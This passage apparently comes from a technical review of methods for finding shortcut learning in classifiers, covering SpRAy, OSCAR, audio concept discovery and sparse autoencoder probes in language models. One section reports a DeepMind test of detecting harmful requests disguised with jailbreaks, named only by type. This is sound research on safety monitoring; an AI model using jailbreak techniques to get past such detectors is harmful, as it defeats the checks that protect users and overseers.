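A word's gradient is a vector (a list of numbers). Scoring words by the vector's length was almost perfect for BERT but the worst of these methods for the LSTM. Averaging the numbers instead reduced precision for BERT from 0.98 to about 0.42. With the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut but only 35% of the tokens in one of the two-token tests. A developer can't choose a method by looking at its highlights, because an unfaithful method may highlight plausible words. Bastings and colleagues recommend planting a shortcut of the suspected type and using whichever method finds it. Their figures come from a single run of each model, so small differences in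 the table mean little.

This procedure requires a guess about the type of shortcut but not the word itself, which puts it between the known and the unknown case. It measures only whether a method finds a shortcut that exists. Testing for false alarms requires a cue that the model has not learned to use. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) creates such a cue by adding the word "peach" to 95% of the sentences with one label, but only in the test data. The model can't have learned this link in training, so an explanation that ranked "peach" highly could lead a developer to suspect a shortcut that doesn't exist.

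A list of suspicious words can be tested using only the model's predictions. *UNMASK* (2026) screens each cue on examples that contain it but don't have the label it usually goes with. Suppose a film director's name usually appears in positive reviews, and a model mistakes 20% of negative reviews with the name for positive ones (40 of 200), but only 10% of those without it (80 of 800). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (z = 3.9). The name might still not be the cause, since reviews that mention the director may share other words, so *UNMASK* uses the screen only to choose which cues to test further with altered texts. A saliency method could supply the list of words, but so could a count of the words most strongly associated with each label.

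## Searching whole datasets of explanations for shortcuts

Participants in the blinded study had to spot a shortcut by reading explanations themselves. A program can instead compute an explanation for every input in a dataset and look for recurring patterns. This might help because, as Delzer and Bender point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, a model that relies on a watermark can have sensible heat maps for every image without a watermark. So a person would have to look at many maps before concluding that the model had learned no shortcut.

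### Clustering heat maps with SpRAy

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), in 2019. In a famous example from their work, a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

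SpRAy usually starts from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that shares out the model's output backwards through the network, one layer at a time. If z_ij is what neuron i contributes to the input of neuron j in the next layer, and R_j is the relevance that j has already received, then neuron i gets

R_i = Σⱼ [ z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j ] · R_j

Suppose the output is 4, of which 3 came from one hidden neuron and 1 from another. Pixels a and b contributed 2 and 4 to the first neuron, so they get a third and two thirds of its relevance, or 1 and 2. They contributed equally to the second neuron, so they get 0.5 each. Pixel a gets a total of 1.5 and pixel b gets 2.5, which add up to the output of 4. The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.9, a relevance of 1 is split into 50 and −49, so practical versions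 modify the formula.

SpRAy computes such a map for every image of interest and often shrinks the maps, which saves time and makes the result less sensitive to small differences. It then measures how similar each pair of maps, h_i and h_j, is:

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

Two maps σ apart have a similarity of 0.61, and two maps 3σ apart have a similarity of 0.01. One common version sets the similarity to zero unless one map is among the other's nearest neighbours. Spectral clustering then uses the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S, where S holds the similarities and D holds each map's total similarity to the others. The eigenvalues of L indicate how many groups there are, and its eigenvectors indicate which group each map belongs to.

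For example, a model's maps for four pictures of horses might highlight the animal in the first two and the tag in the last two. If the similarity is 0.9 within each pair and 0.05 between maps from different pairs, and each map's similarity to itself is ignored, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.2, 1.9 and 1.9. The large gap after the second eigenvalue suggests two groups, and the signs of the eigenvector for 0.2, (1, 1, −1, −1), separate the animal maps from the tag maps. If all four maps were equally similar, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, which would suggest a single group.

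When there are thousands of maps, the program clusters them by their values in several eigenvectors or plots them as points in two dimensions. A person then looks at some pictures from each cluster to work out what they have in common. If one cluster contains pictures of horses with a tag, the person can test whether the model depends on the tag by covering it, or pasting it onto a picture of another animal, and running the model again.

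Delzer and Bender illustrate the method with handwritten digits. Half of the zeros were red and all the other images were white, so a model could recognise some zeros by colour. SpRAy's chart for the zeros had two distinct clusters, one for colour and one for shape. Clustering the images themselves would also have separated red zeros from white ones. Clustering the maps is more useful when images differ in many ways and the model relies on only a few of those differences.

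### When the telling images are rare

Delzer and Bender also tested SpRAy on the much harder task of identifying which images had the cue. Many methods for correcting a model need this information, which is slow to collect by hand. They trained small image classifiers using datasets of 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In one version of each dataset, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of the images of both classes, which left ten exceptions in each class. In the other version, half of the first class had the cue but only 2% of the second class did, which left ten exceptions in total.

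The cues ranged from simple to complicated. One classifier had to tell dark squares from bright ones, and the brightness of the background was the cue. A second had to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, and the cue was a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. A third had to recognise blond hair, with gender as the cue. The fourth looked for breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose images had different tints.

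| Task and cue | Exceptions in | Exceptions | Images SpRAy picked out | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background | Both classes | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Squares, background | One class | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiles, watermark | Both classes | 20 | 42 | 13 |
| Smiles, watermark | One class | 10 | No usable result | – |
| Cancer, hospital tint | Both classes | 20 | 11, all in one class | 8 |
| Cancer, hospital tint | One class | 10 | 11 | 9 |
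| Blond hair, gender | Both versions | 20 and 10 | No usable result | – |

SpRAy worked well only for the squares. Its failures on smiles are surprising, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had used a watermark, the tag on horse photographs, as their example. But that tag was either there or not, whereas the celebrity photographs all had a watermark, which varied only in boldness.

Even the successes probably overstate what a developer could achieve. Delzer and Bender knew what the cue was, tried many settings, and usually had to draw the clusters by hand because automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. They doubt that someone who did not know about the cue could have found the same clusters.

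They also noticed that readable heat maps did not make SpRAy more successful. On the celebrity photographs, maps that made sense to a person often clustered poorly, while rather poor-looking maps of the squares clustered well. Clustering only requires the maps to be consistent within a group and different between groups. The best network layer to take the maps from also varied, and for the squares it was an intermediate one.

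Two of the failures may have been discoveries. In the cancer images, SpRAy separated out a few pictures with a black bar across them, all from one hospital and all in the healthy class. For blond hair, it often grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender treat these clusters as distractions because, without labels for the black bar or the background, they could not measure how the model performed with and without them. But a developer looking for unsuspected shortcuts would want to find such clusters. Painting a black bar over some images of cancerous tissue and rerunning the classifier would have been a quick way to test whether it relied on the bar.

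### Naming a shortcut in sound

With SpRAy, a person has to look at each cluster and work out what its members have in common. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, used language models for this step. Their method first finds the parts of each clip that influence the classifier's output. It splits the clip into 100-millisecond segments, silences different combinations of them, and trains a second model to predict the classifier's output from which segments were silenced. This resembles LIME, but the second model is a random forest instead of a linear model.

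The method keeps roughly the most important tenth of each clip and silences the rest. Six audio-language models, which take sound as input and produce text, then describe what remains. For each of the six, a separate language model reads the descriptions of 30 clips per class and proposes five concepts that recur in that class but not in the others. A concept goes on the final list if it came from at least three of the six sets of descriptions, which filters out some of the sounds that a single model describes but that aren't in the clips.

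Bolaños and colleagues tested this on five kinds of sound from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled recordings. They paired each sound with another that often accompanies it, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips in which the target sound always came with its companion, and another on clips without the companion. To find out whether the first classifier had learned a shortcut, they tested it on clips with and without the companion and checked whether the difference in results was statistically significant. They did not tell the language models which companion sound to look for.

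In the table, recall is the average of the share of target clips that the classifier recognised and the share of other clips that it correctly rejected. The numbers in brackets show how many of the six audio-language models supported each concept.

| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Concepts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter (5), applause (4) |
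| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech (5), car engine (4) |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking (4), water splashing (3) |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |

Four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the method identified it specifically for three of them. For the fourth, it reported only a "continuous sound", although someone listening to the clips could probably recognise it as wind. Only one of the six models identified the wind, and the method required three to agree, so it discarded the right answer.

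The shortcuts were stronger than the recall figures suggest. The other clips were identical in both tests, so the whole fall in recall came from the target clips, and the share of target clips that the classifier recognised must have fallen by twice as much. For liquids, that is a fall of about 54 percentage points, or 27 of the 50 test clips.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms in six classifiers. The dog classifier had not learned to rely on the clock, and no clock appeared in its list. The other five were trained without companion sounds, and none produced a concept matching the missing companion. But six classifiers are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a method with a 39% rate would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in six attempts.

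This count also covers only the companion sounds. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, "beep" received the most votes, four against three for applause itself. Bolaños and colleagues attribute this to background music in about half of the clips, which can sound like a beep when the silencing cuts it short. They present such concepts as a strength of the method because these concepts may reveal further shortcuts in the data. However, they did not test whether the classifier used the music, and the beep may come from the silencing rather than the recording.

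An obvious baseline is to have the same audio-language models describe the whole clips, without any explanation. If all the applause clips contain laughter, those descriptions would probably mention it too. The dog clips are the best evidence that the explanation adds information, because they contained clocks that the classifier ignored and the method did not report. But the models might also have missed a quiet clock in the full recording.

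### Testing for a named attribute

SpRAy and the audio method can find a cue that nobody named in advance. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) instead start from a suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. Their method, OSCAR, tests whether a model's maps suggest that the model relies on that attribute.

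Some medical shortcuts are easy to recognise once a map highlights them. For example, Achara and colleagues cite DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) on COVID-19 detection, where the shortcuts came from text and from the marks that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. A shortcut based on sex is harder to recognise, because networks can predict sex from a brain scan but clinicians generally can't identify the features that reveal it.

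OSCAR compares three models. The first is the one under audit. The second was trained for the same task on data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated. The third predicts the attribute. For each model, OSCAR divides every saliency map into blocks, ranks the blocks by their average attribution, and takes each block's median rank over all the test images. This produces one ranking of the blocks per model.

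If the audited model relies on the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's. But two models might both highlight the middle of the picture simply because the face is there. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever the balanced model can account for. With r for the ordinary correlation between two rankings, and T, A and B for the audited, attribute and balanced models, it is

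ρ = (r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)]

If r_TB is 0.5 and r_AB is 0.4, a correlation of 0.7 between the audited and attribute models gives ρ = 0.63. A correlation of 0.2 gives ρ = 0, because both models' resemblance to the balanced model explains all of it.

To test for significance, OSCAR shuffles the blocks 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is as strong as the real one. This test is probably too lenient. Most of the maps came from Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer, which in ResNet50 is a grid of only 7 by 7 cells. Enlarging this grid to the size of the image gives neighbouring blocks similar values, but the shuffling treats them as independent.

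Achara and colleagues trained models to detect blond hair in celebrity photographs and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In each training set of 10,000 images, all but 50 followed a link between the label and the person's sex. The table gives the partial correlation and the worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of label and sex. The last two columns give results for an attempted repair.

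| Images and network | Partial correlation | Worst-group accuracy | After repair | After random repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, ResNet50 | 0.96 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Celebrities, InceptionV3 | 0.85 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| X-rays, ResNet50 | 0.91 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.79 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

A third task, detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, had a partial correlation of 0.89. When Achara and colleagues added more exceptions to the training data, worst-group accuracy rose and the correlation fell, to below zero for the celebrity photographs and towards zero for the X-rays. The performance of a linear probe that predicted sex from the model's features hardly changed. For ResNet50 on the celebrity photographs, the probe's AUC was 0.982 with 25 exceptions per group and 0.972 with balanced data. A model can therefore contain information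 about sex without relying on it, and OSCAR is better than the probe at showing whether the model relies on it.

Worst-group accuracy also distinguishes them, and it is much simpler. It requires test images labelled for sex, but OSCAR requires such labels too, along with two more models and a balanced training set. OSCAR adds little to that check for detecting the shortcut, but it may help to locate it. In the celebrity photographs, the blocks that contributed most to the correlation were in the lower part of the face, while in the X-rays they were spread widely.

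Achara and colleagues used the repair to test whether those locations matter. They changed the weight of the model's features in the blocks linked to sex and in those linked to the task, choosing the amounts on three quarters of the test images and measuring accuracy on the rest. On the celebrity photographs, the repair helped one network a lot and the other moderately. Moving the weights to random places did not reliably help, so the locations mattered for these photographs. On the X-rays, the repair made little difference. OSCAR also needs the images to be aligned, because each block has to show roughly the same part of the face or chest in every image.

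### Several patterns in one dataset

An average over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some of the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) computes the same partial correlation for each image separately and makes two maps per image. One map shows which blocks contribute to the audited model's resemblance to the attribute model, and the other shows which contribute to its resemblance to the balanced model. The paper then uses non-negative matrix factorisation to describe each image's pair of maps as a mixture of eight recurring patterns.

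The patterns can show where a model fails. For one network trained to recognise blond hair, nine of the ten photographs that best matched one pattern showed men and eight showed people with blond hair. The network got nine of the ten wrong. Achara and colleagues tested this more widely by learning the patterns and their error rates from half of the test images, then picking the 20% of the remaining images that seemed riskiest. On all five datasets, these contained well over 20% of the errors. A random choice would find about 20%, which is easy to beat when the method already uses information about which kinds of image the model gets wrong.

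A block can stand out in a shortcut map because both models largely ignore it. Its contribution is the product of two numbers, each measuring how far one model's ranking of the block departs from what the conditioning model would predict. If both models rank a block unusually low, both numbers are negative, so their product is positive. Departures of −2 and −1.5 give 3, for example, while departures of 1 and 1.2 give only 1.2. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen and warn against treating the maps as evidence of what causes a prediction.

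Achara and colleagues tested the maps more directly by covering an eighth of each image and measuring the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. If the shortcut maps marked the cues that the model relied on, covering those regions should have narrowed the gap. It did so in only five of 20 comparisons, three of them on chest X-rays. Covering the regions in the task maps usually did more damage than covering random ones, so those maps found parts of the image that the model needed. A covered patch is unfamiliar to the model, which may explain some of the poor results for the shortcut maps.

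Changing the features inside the network worked better. Achara and colleagues weakened the features in shortcut regions and strengthened those in task regions, then recomputed the maps and weakened the remaining shortcut regions four more times. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst groups for a vision transformer. The last column is for the balanced model that the method uses for comparison.

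| Dataset | Before | After one change | After five | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity hair colour | 23.7 | 19.7 | 13.9 | 7 |
| Chest X-rays | 36.9 | 24.1 | 16.6 | 10 |
| Birds on land or water | 41.6 | 31.9 | 23.9 | 6 |
| Cancer in tissue | 31.6 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 11 |
| Skin lesions | 38.2 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 14 |

The changes narrowed the gap on every dataset without lowering overall accuracy by more than 0.4 points. But the balanced model had an even smaller gap on all five datasets, and making the maps requires training it first. A developer could therefore deploy it instead of the audited model. The repair would make more sense if the balanced model were much less accurate overall, for instance because it was trained on a far smaller dataset.

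### Correcting a model with and without explanations

Developers often don't have enough images for a balanced model. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a classifier in that situation, with only eight training images in each rare group. Two use no explanations:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network, giving more weight to groups with large errors.

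The others use tools from explanation methods. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC find a direction in the network's activations that represents the cue, much as TCAV does for a concept. P-ClArC sets every image's value along that direction to the average for images without the cue. For example, if the second of two activations represents a watermark and averages 1 in images without one, P-ClArC changes activations of (3, 5) to (3, 1). RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction, similar to the penalties on saliency outside a mask in the X-ray experiments.

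Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters pictures so that the model's prediction changes, then shows them to a teacher. For example, if the model now predicts "smiling" but only a watermark has changed, the teacher says that the person still isn't smiling. CFKD then adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label, which gives the rare groups more examples.

The table gives each model's accuracy averaged over the four groups. All the methods except CFKD received the correct group labels. "Both" and "one" again indicate whether the exceptions were in both classes or only one. The follicle task is to tell growing ovarian follicles from dormant ones, and it has a natural shortcut and larger groups.

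| Task | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, both | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, one | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiles, both | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiles, one | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond hair, both | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond hair, one | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
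| Cancer, both | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Cancer, one | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

A method based on explanation tools did best on eight of the nine tasks, and CFKD did best on six. This is the study's strongest result in favour of explanations, but Bender had helped to invent CFKD, and the comparison was uneven. The teacher was another classifier in place of a person, and it was trained on balanced data that the other methods did not use. Anyone who had that classifier could deploy it instead. A human teacher would have to judge four altered pictures for each original, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images, whereas labelling the originals for the cue would take 1,000 judgements. The extra work might be worthwhile because the human teacher would not need to know what the cue was.

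The two methods without explanations were at a disadvantage. DFR normally retrains on images that the model has not seen. Here it reused training images, most of which the model already classified correctly, so it had little to learn from. It did much better on follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but Delzer and Bender applied it to one that had already learned the shortcut.

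The choice of settings for each method also depended partly on luck. Outside the follicle task, the validation data held only two images from each rare group, so one more mistake on a rare image lowered the average score by 12.5 points. For methods with many possible settings, such as RR-ClArC, the selected version was most likely to be one that got those images right by chance.

In practice the group labels would have to be produced somehow, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy on the five tasks where it had produced usable ones. The uncorrected models averaged 63.7 on these tasks. RR-ClArC averaged 79.1 with the correct labels and 75.8 with SpRAy's, and the other three methods lost between 1 and 4 points when they used SpRAy's labels. On average, therefore, most of the improvement remained. But on follicles RR-ClArC fell from 79.8 to 68.8, which is worse than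 no correction, and the averages exclude the four tasks where SpRAy had failed.

### Deciding that a pattern is spurious

None of these methods can determine from the maps alone whether a recurring pattern is a shortcut. For example, biologists classify a follicle by its layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so a classifier can do fairly well by using size. A cluster of maps from large follicles would look reasonable to anyone who didn't know that size is an invalid criterion.

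OSCAR and its successor avoid this problem by having the user name the attribute at the start, so the user must already suspect it and have labels for it. Achara and colleagues suggest first running a program that finds groups of images with high error rates, then using those groups to decide which attributes to test. With SpRAy, the user makes this decision at the end, after trying different settings and looking through the clusters.

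The audio method requires the least work from its user, who only has to read a few phrases for each class. Whether "laughter" counts as a shortcut for applause still depends on what the model is used for. Relying on laughter might do no harm in a program that edits recordings of comedy shows, but it would in one that has to find applause after a concert. Bolaños and colleagues counted an audit as successful if the right phrase was on the list. They did not test whether a person who read "beep", "explosion" and "laughter" in such lists would know which of them to investigate.

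## Sparse autoencoder features in language models

A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's activations into a long list of candidate concepts, which a person can read, test or delete. Researchers have used these concepts to build detectors meant to keep working on new data, but simpler methods have usually made better detectors. They have also used the concepts to expose spurious correlations. The evidence for this use is more favourable, though simpler methods often find the same correlations.

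### How a sparse autoencoder works

In this field, a "feature" is a direction in a model's activations that seems to stand for a concept, and not a word or pixel of the input. A language model can represent more concepts than it has numbers in a layer, so each number takes part in many of them and is hard to interpret by itself. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It is a small network that rebuilds the activations, x, as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

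x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The network calculates each activity with a linear formula and sets negative results to zero. Training reduces the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activations. The second term penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero for any one input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise lower it by making the activities tiny and the directions very long.

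Suppose the activations are (3, 3) and the collection holds three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two directions together reproduce the activations with an activity of 3 each, which gives a penalty of 6λ. The third reproduces them alone with an activity of 4.24, which gives a penalty of 4.24λ, so the loss is lower when only the third is used. The penalty also makes the reproduction slightly inexact, because if λ is 1, the loss is lowest when the third feature has an activity of 3.74 rather than 4.24.

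The autoencoder learns its features without concept labels. To interpret a feature, a person or another language model reads the texts on which it is most active and writes a description.

The usual baseline is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one concept in the raw activations. A probe on features instead uses the values of one or a few autoencoder features. These values are computed from the raw activations, so they contain no information that the activations lack. They can help only by leading the probe to learn a better rule.

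### The hope of a test set for safety

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model by Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, but about 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

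Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that appears safe in training will also be safe in deployment. They say this requires the analysis to hold up on data unlike the training data, and they give two reasons for optimism. First, the autoencoders were trained only on text, but their features also responded to pictures. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on photographs of the bridge. Second, features tended to respond to both abstract and concrete versions of a concept, such as a discussion of security vulnerabilities and insecure code.

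They call these observations very preliminary and say that their work does not show that any feature is useful for safety. They did compare some features with linear probes, which they built from the same few examples they had used to identify each feature. They could not interpret any of the probes from the texts that activated them most, and in most cases adding the probe's direction to the activations did not change the model's behaviour as expected. But they built each probe by simply subtracting one set of activations from another, and a probe trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples can do much better.

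### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test with a larger training set. The task was to use the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about 9 billion parameters, to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. They expected probes on a few features to generalise better than linear probes, because a linear probe can use thousands of small correlations in the training data.

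To make the task harder, they disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They also put dangerous-sounding text inside harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The out-of-distribution test used different sources, different jailbreaks and different harmless requests.

| | Training and validation | OOD test |
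|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only look toxic, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including a role play and a string of odd characters | Two others |
| Harmless requests about a text | Count its words, ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals, find synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

This tests OOD generalisation rather than OOD detection. A good detector of harmful requests should give a harmless prompt a low score even if the prompt is unfamiliar, so the results provide no evidence about whether autoencoder features can flag unfamiliar inputs.

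The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The best single feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on around 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar data, but their performance dropped more than the linear probe's on the OOD data, although Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

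The autoencoder caused part of the problem by discarding useful information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations, x̂, it scored only 0.0018 lower on familiar test data than a probe trained on the raw activations. On the OOD data it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the autoencoder trained on chats. A check on familiar data would therefore not have revealed the loss.

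Limiting a probe to a few features makes it simpler but doesn't favor the right concept. Suppose a feature for danger separates 95% of the training examples, and a feature for question marks separates 97% because almost none of the harmful prompts are questions. A probe limited to one feature will use the one for question marks. Smith and colleagues list this problem among their possible explanations, along with missing features and the possibility that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts.

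The linear probe was almost perfect, so features could not have done much better. Smith and colleagues had said in advance that coming close with a different method would also be encouraging, so the remaining gap is still a negative result. But an early version of the data had the question-mark problem, since only the harmless collection included questions. Smith and colleagues found this by inspecting the features that best separated the two collections, and then corrected the data. The comparison was therefore slightly unfair to the features, because the linear probe also benefited from the correction.

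### What the DeepMind team concluded

Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment" and turned to other methods. Besides the harmful-intent test, they cited other groups' poor results when using the features to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. They also noted that successes against proper baselines were rare and mostly in contrived settings. They still recommend the features for investigating mysterious failures, and they offer the view that the field has invested too much in them only as speculation.

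The team disagreed about how much the probing result shows, according to one member in an exchange that Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, copied into the comments on the post. That member argues that features close to the linear probe would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests either that harmful intent isn't a true concept in the model or that the autoencoders failed to find it.

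Marks doubts that the experiment tests autoencoders. He argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not make probes on a few features generalise much better than linear probes. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, and he had seen no strong reason to expect that. His objection is persuasive as a theoretical point, and the question-mark example supports it. But on this evidence, a developer who needs a detector for harmful requests should use the linear probe, whatever the reason for the gap.

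### More datasets and harder conditions

A single task with an almost perfect baseline is a narrow test. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They looked for an advantage in four difficult conditions:

- Scarce data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
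- Unbalanced classes: between 5% and 95% of the examples in one class.
- Noisy labels: up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- Covariate shift: test texts altered or translated in eight of the datasets.

They chose the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression (a linear probe) and nearest neighbours.

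Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether feature probes would help a developer who already has other methods. For each dataset, they selected the method with the best validation score, once with feature probes among the options and once without, and compared the average test scores. Selecting the best of many feature probes after seeing the test results would have overstated their performance. With plenty of balanced data, a feature probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding feature probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them brought no meaningful improvement with scarce data or unbalanced classes either.

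This procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data, so for noisy labels and covariate shift they compared one feature probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both conditions. In one covariate shift task, which was to detect the phrase "living room", one feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. It was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Templeton and colleagues found many features that worked across languages, but a developer who had seen only English examples could easily have mistaken this feature for one of them.

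The choice of baseline also explains some earlier successes. When both kinds of probe read only the last token of each text, feature probes won on 2.2% of datasets. They won on 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, as researchers at Anthropic had done in a more favourable study. Kantamneni and colleagues then let the baseline use the whole text too, by learning which tokens to attend to, and the feature probes' share fell to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper describes the comparison as using 60. If 46 is right, the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of only five datasets.

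### Whether a question has an answer

Linear probes don't always generalise well either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether a question can be answered from the information available, using data from SQuAD, a collection of short passages with questions about them. On familiar data, the best single features were about 80% accurate and the linear probes about 90%.

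The ranking of the two methods was less consistent on four other datasets. On a second collection of passages and questions, a few of the best features matched the linear probe. On yes-or-no questions, the features did badly. Both methods did well on problems that gave the values of two variables and required a calculation that might include an unknown third one. The last dataset contained questions about the age of either a famous actor or a person with an invented name. The linear probe did badly on these, and a few features did considerably better.

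The results for linear probes also varied a lot between random samples of the same training data. The score of 0.999 in the harmful-intent test may therefore be largely due to that task. In Gemma, information about harmful intent seems to be concentrated at the token that ends the user's message, which makes it easy to read. "Answerable" may be several concepts, since noticing that an equation lacks a variable is different from recognising an actor's name.

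These results give only limited support for using features to detect unanswerable questions. Each dataset had at least one feature with over 80% accuracy, but training on SQuAD often selected different features. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the new datasets. A developer would need labelled examples from each new dataset to know which feature to trust, and could use the same examples to train a better linear probe. Predictors built on causal mechanisms have worked better under distribution shifts, but they detected wrong answers rather than unanswerable questions, and only on tasks where researchers already understood the mechanism.

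### Removing gender from a classifier

All the probes above chose their features automatically, which ignores the main attraction of features: people can understand them. Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person decide which features a classifier may use. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had already tested such a method, called SHIFT.

In one experiment, a classifier learned to predict a person's profession from the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The professions were professor and nurse, and gender perfectly predicted the label in the training data. The training examples therefore gave no way to tell whether the classifier should use profession or gender, as with shape and tag in the factory example.

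SHIFT first estimates how much each feature affects the classifier's output, m. The effect of a feature with activity a is the change in the output when the activity becomes zero:

effect = m(x with a = 0) − m(x)

Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so the method estimates the effects from gradients. If a feature has an activity of 3 and the output rises by 0.5 for each unit of activity, the simplest estimate is that setting the feature to zero lowers the output by 1.5. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate estimate based on integrated gradients. A person then inspects the influential features, judges which ones are irrelevant to the task, and sets those to zero. The developer can then retrain the classifier without them.

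The table gives accuracy on test data in which gender and profession were unrelated. Accuracy for gender measures how well the classifier's output predicts gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column is worst-group accuracy over the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept-bottleneck baseline | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
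| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ideal reference ("oracle") | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

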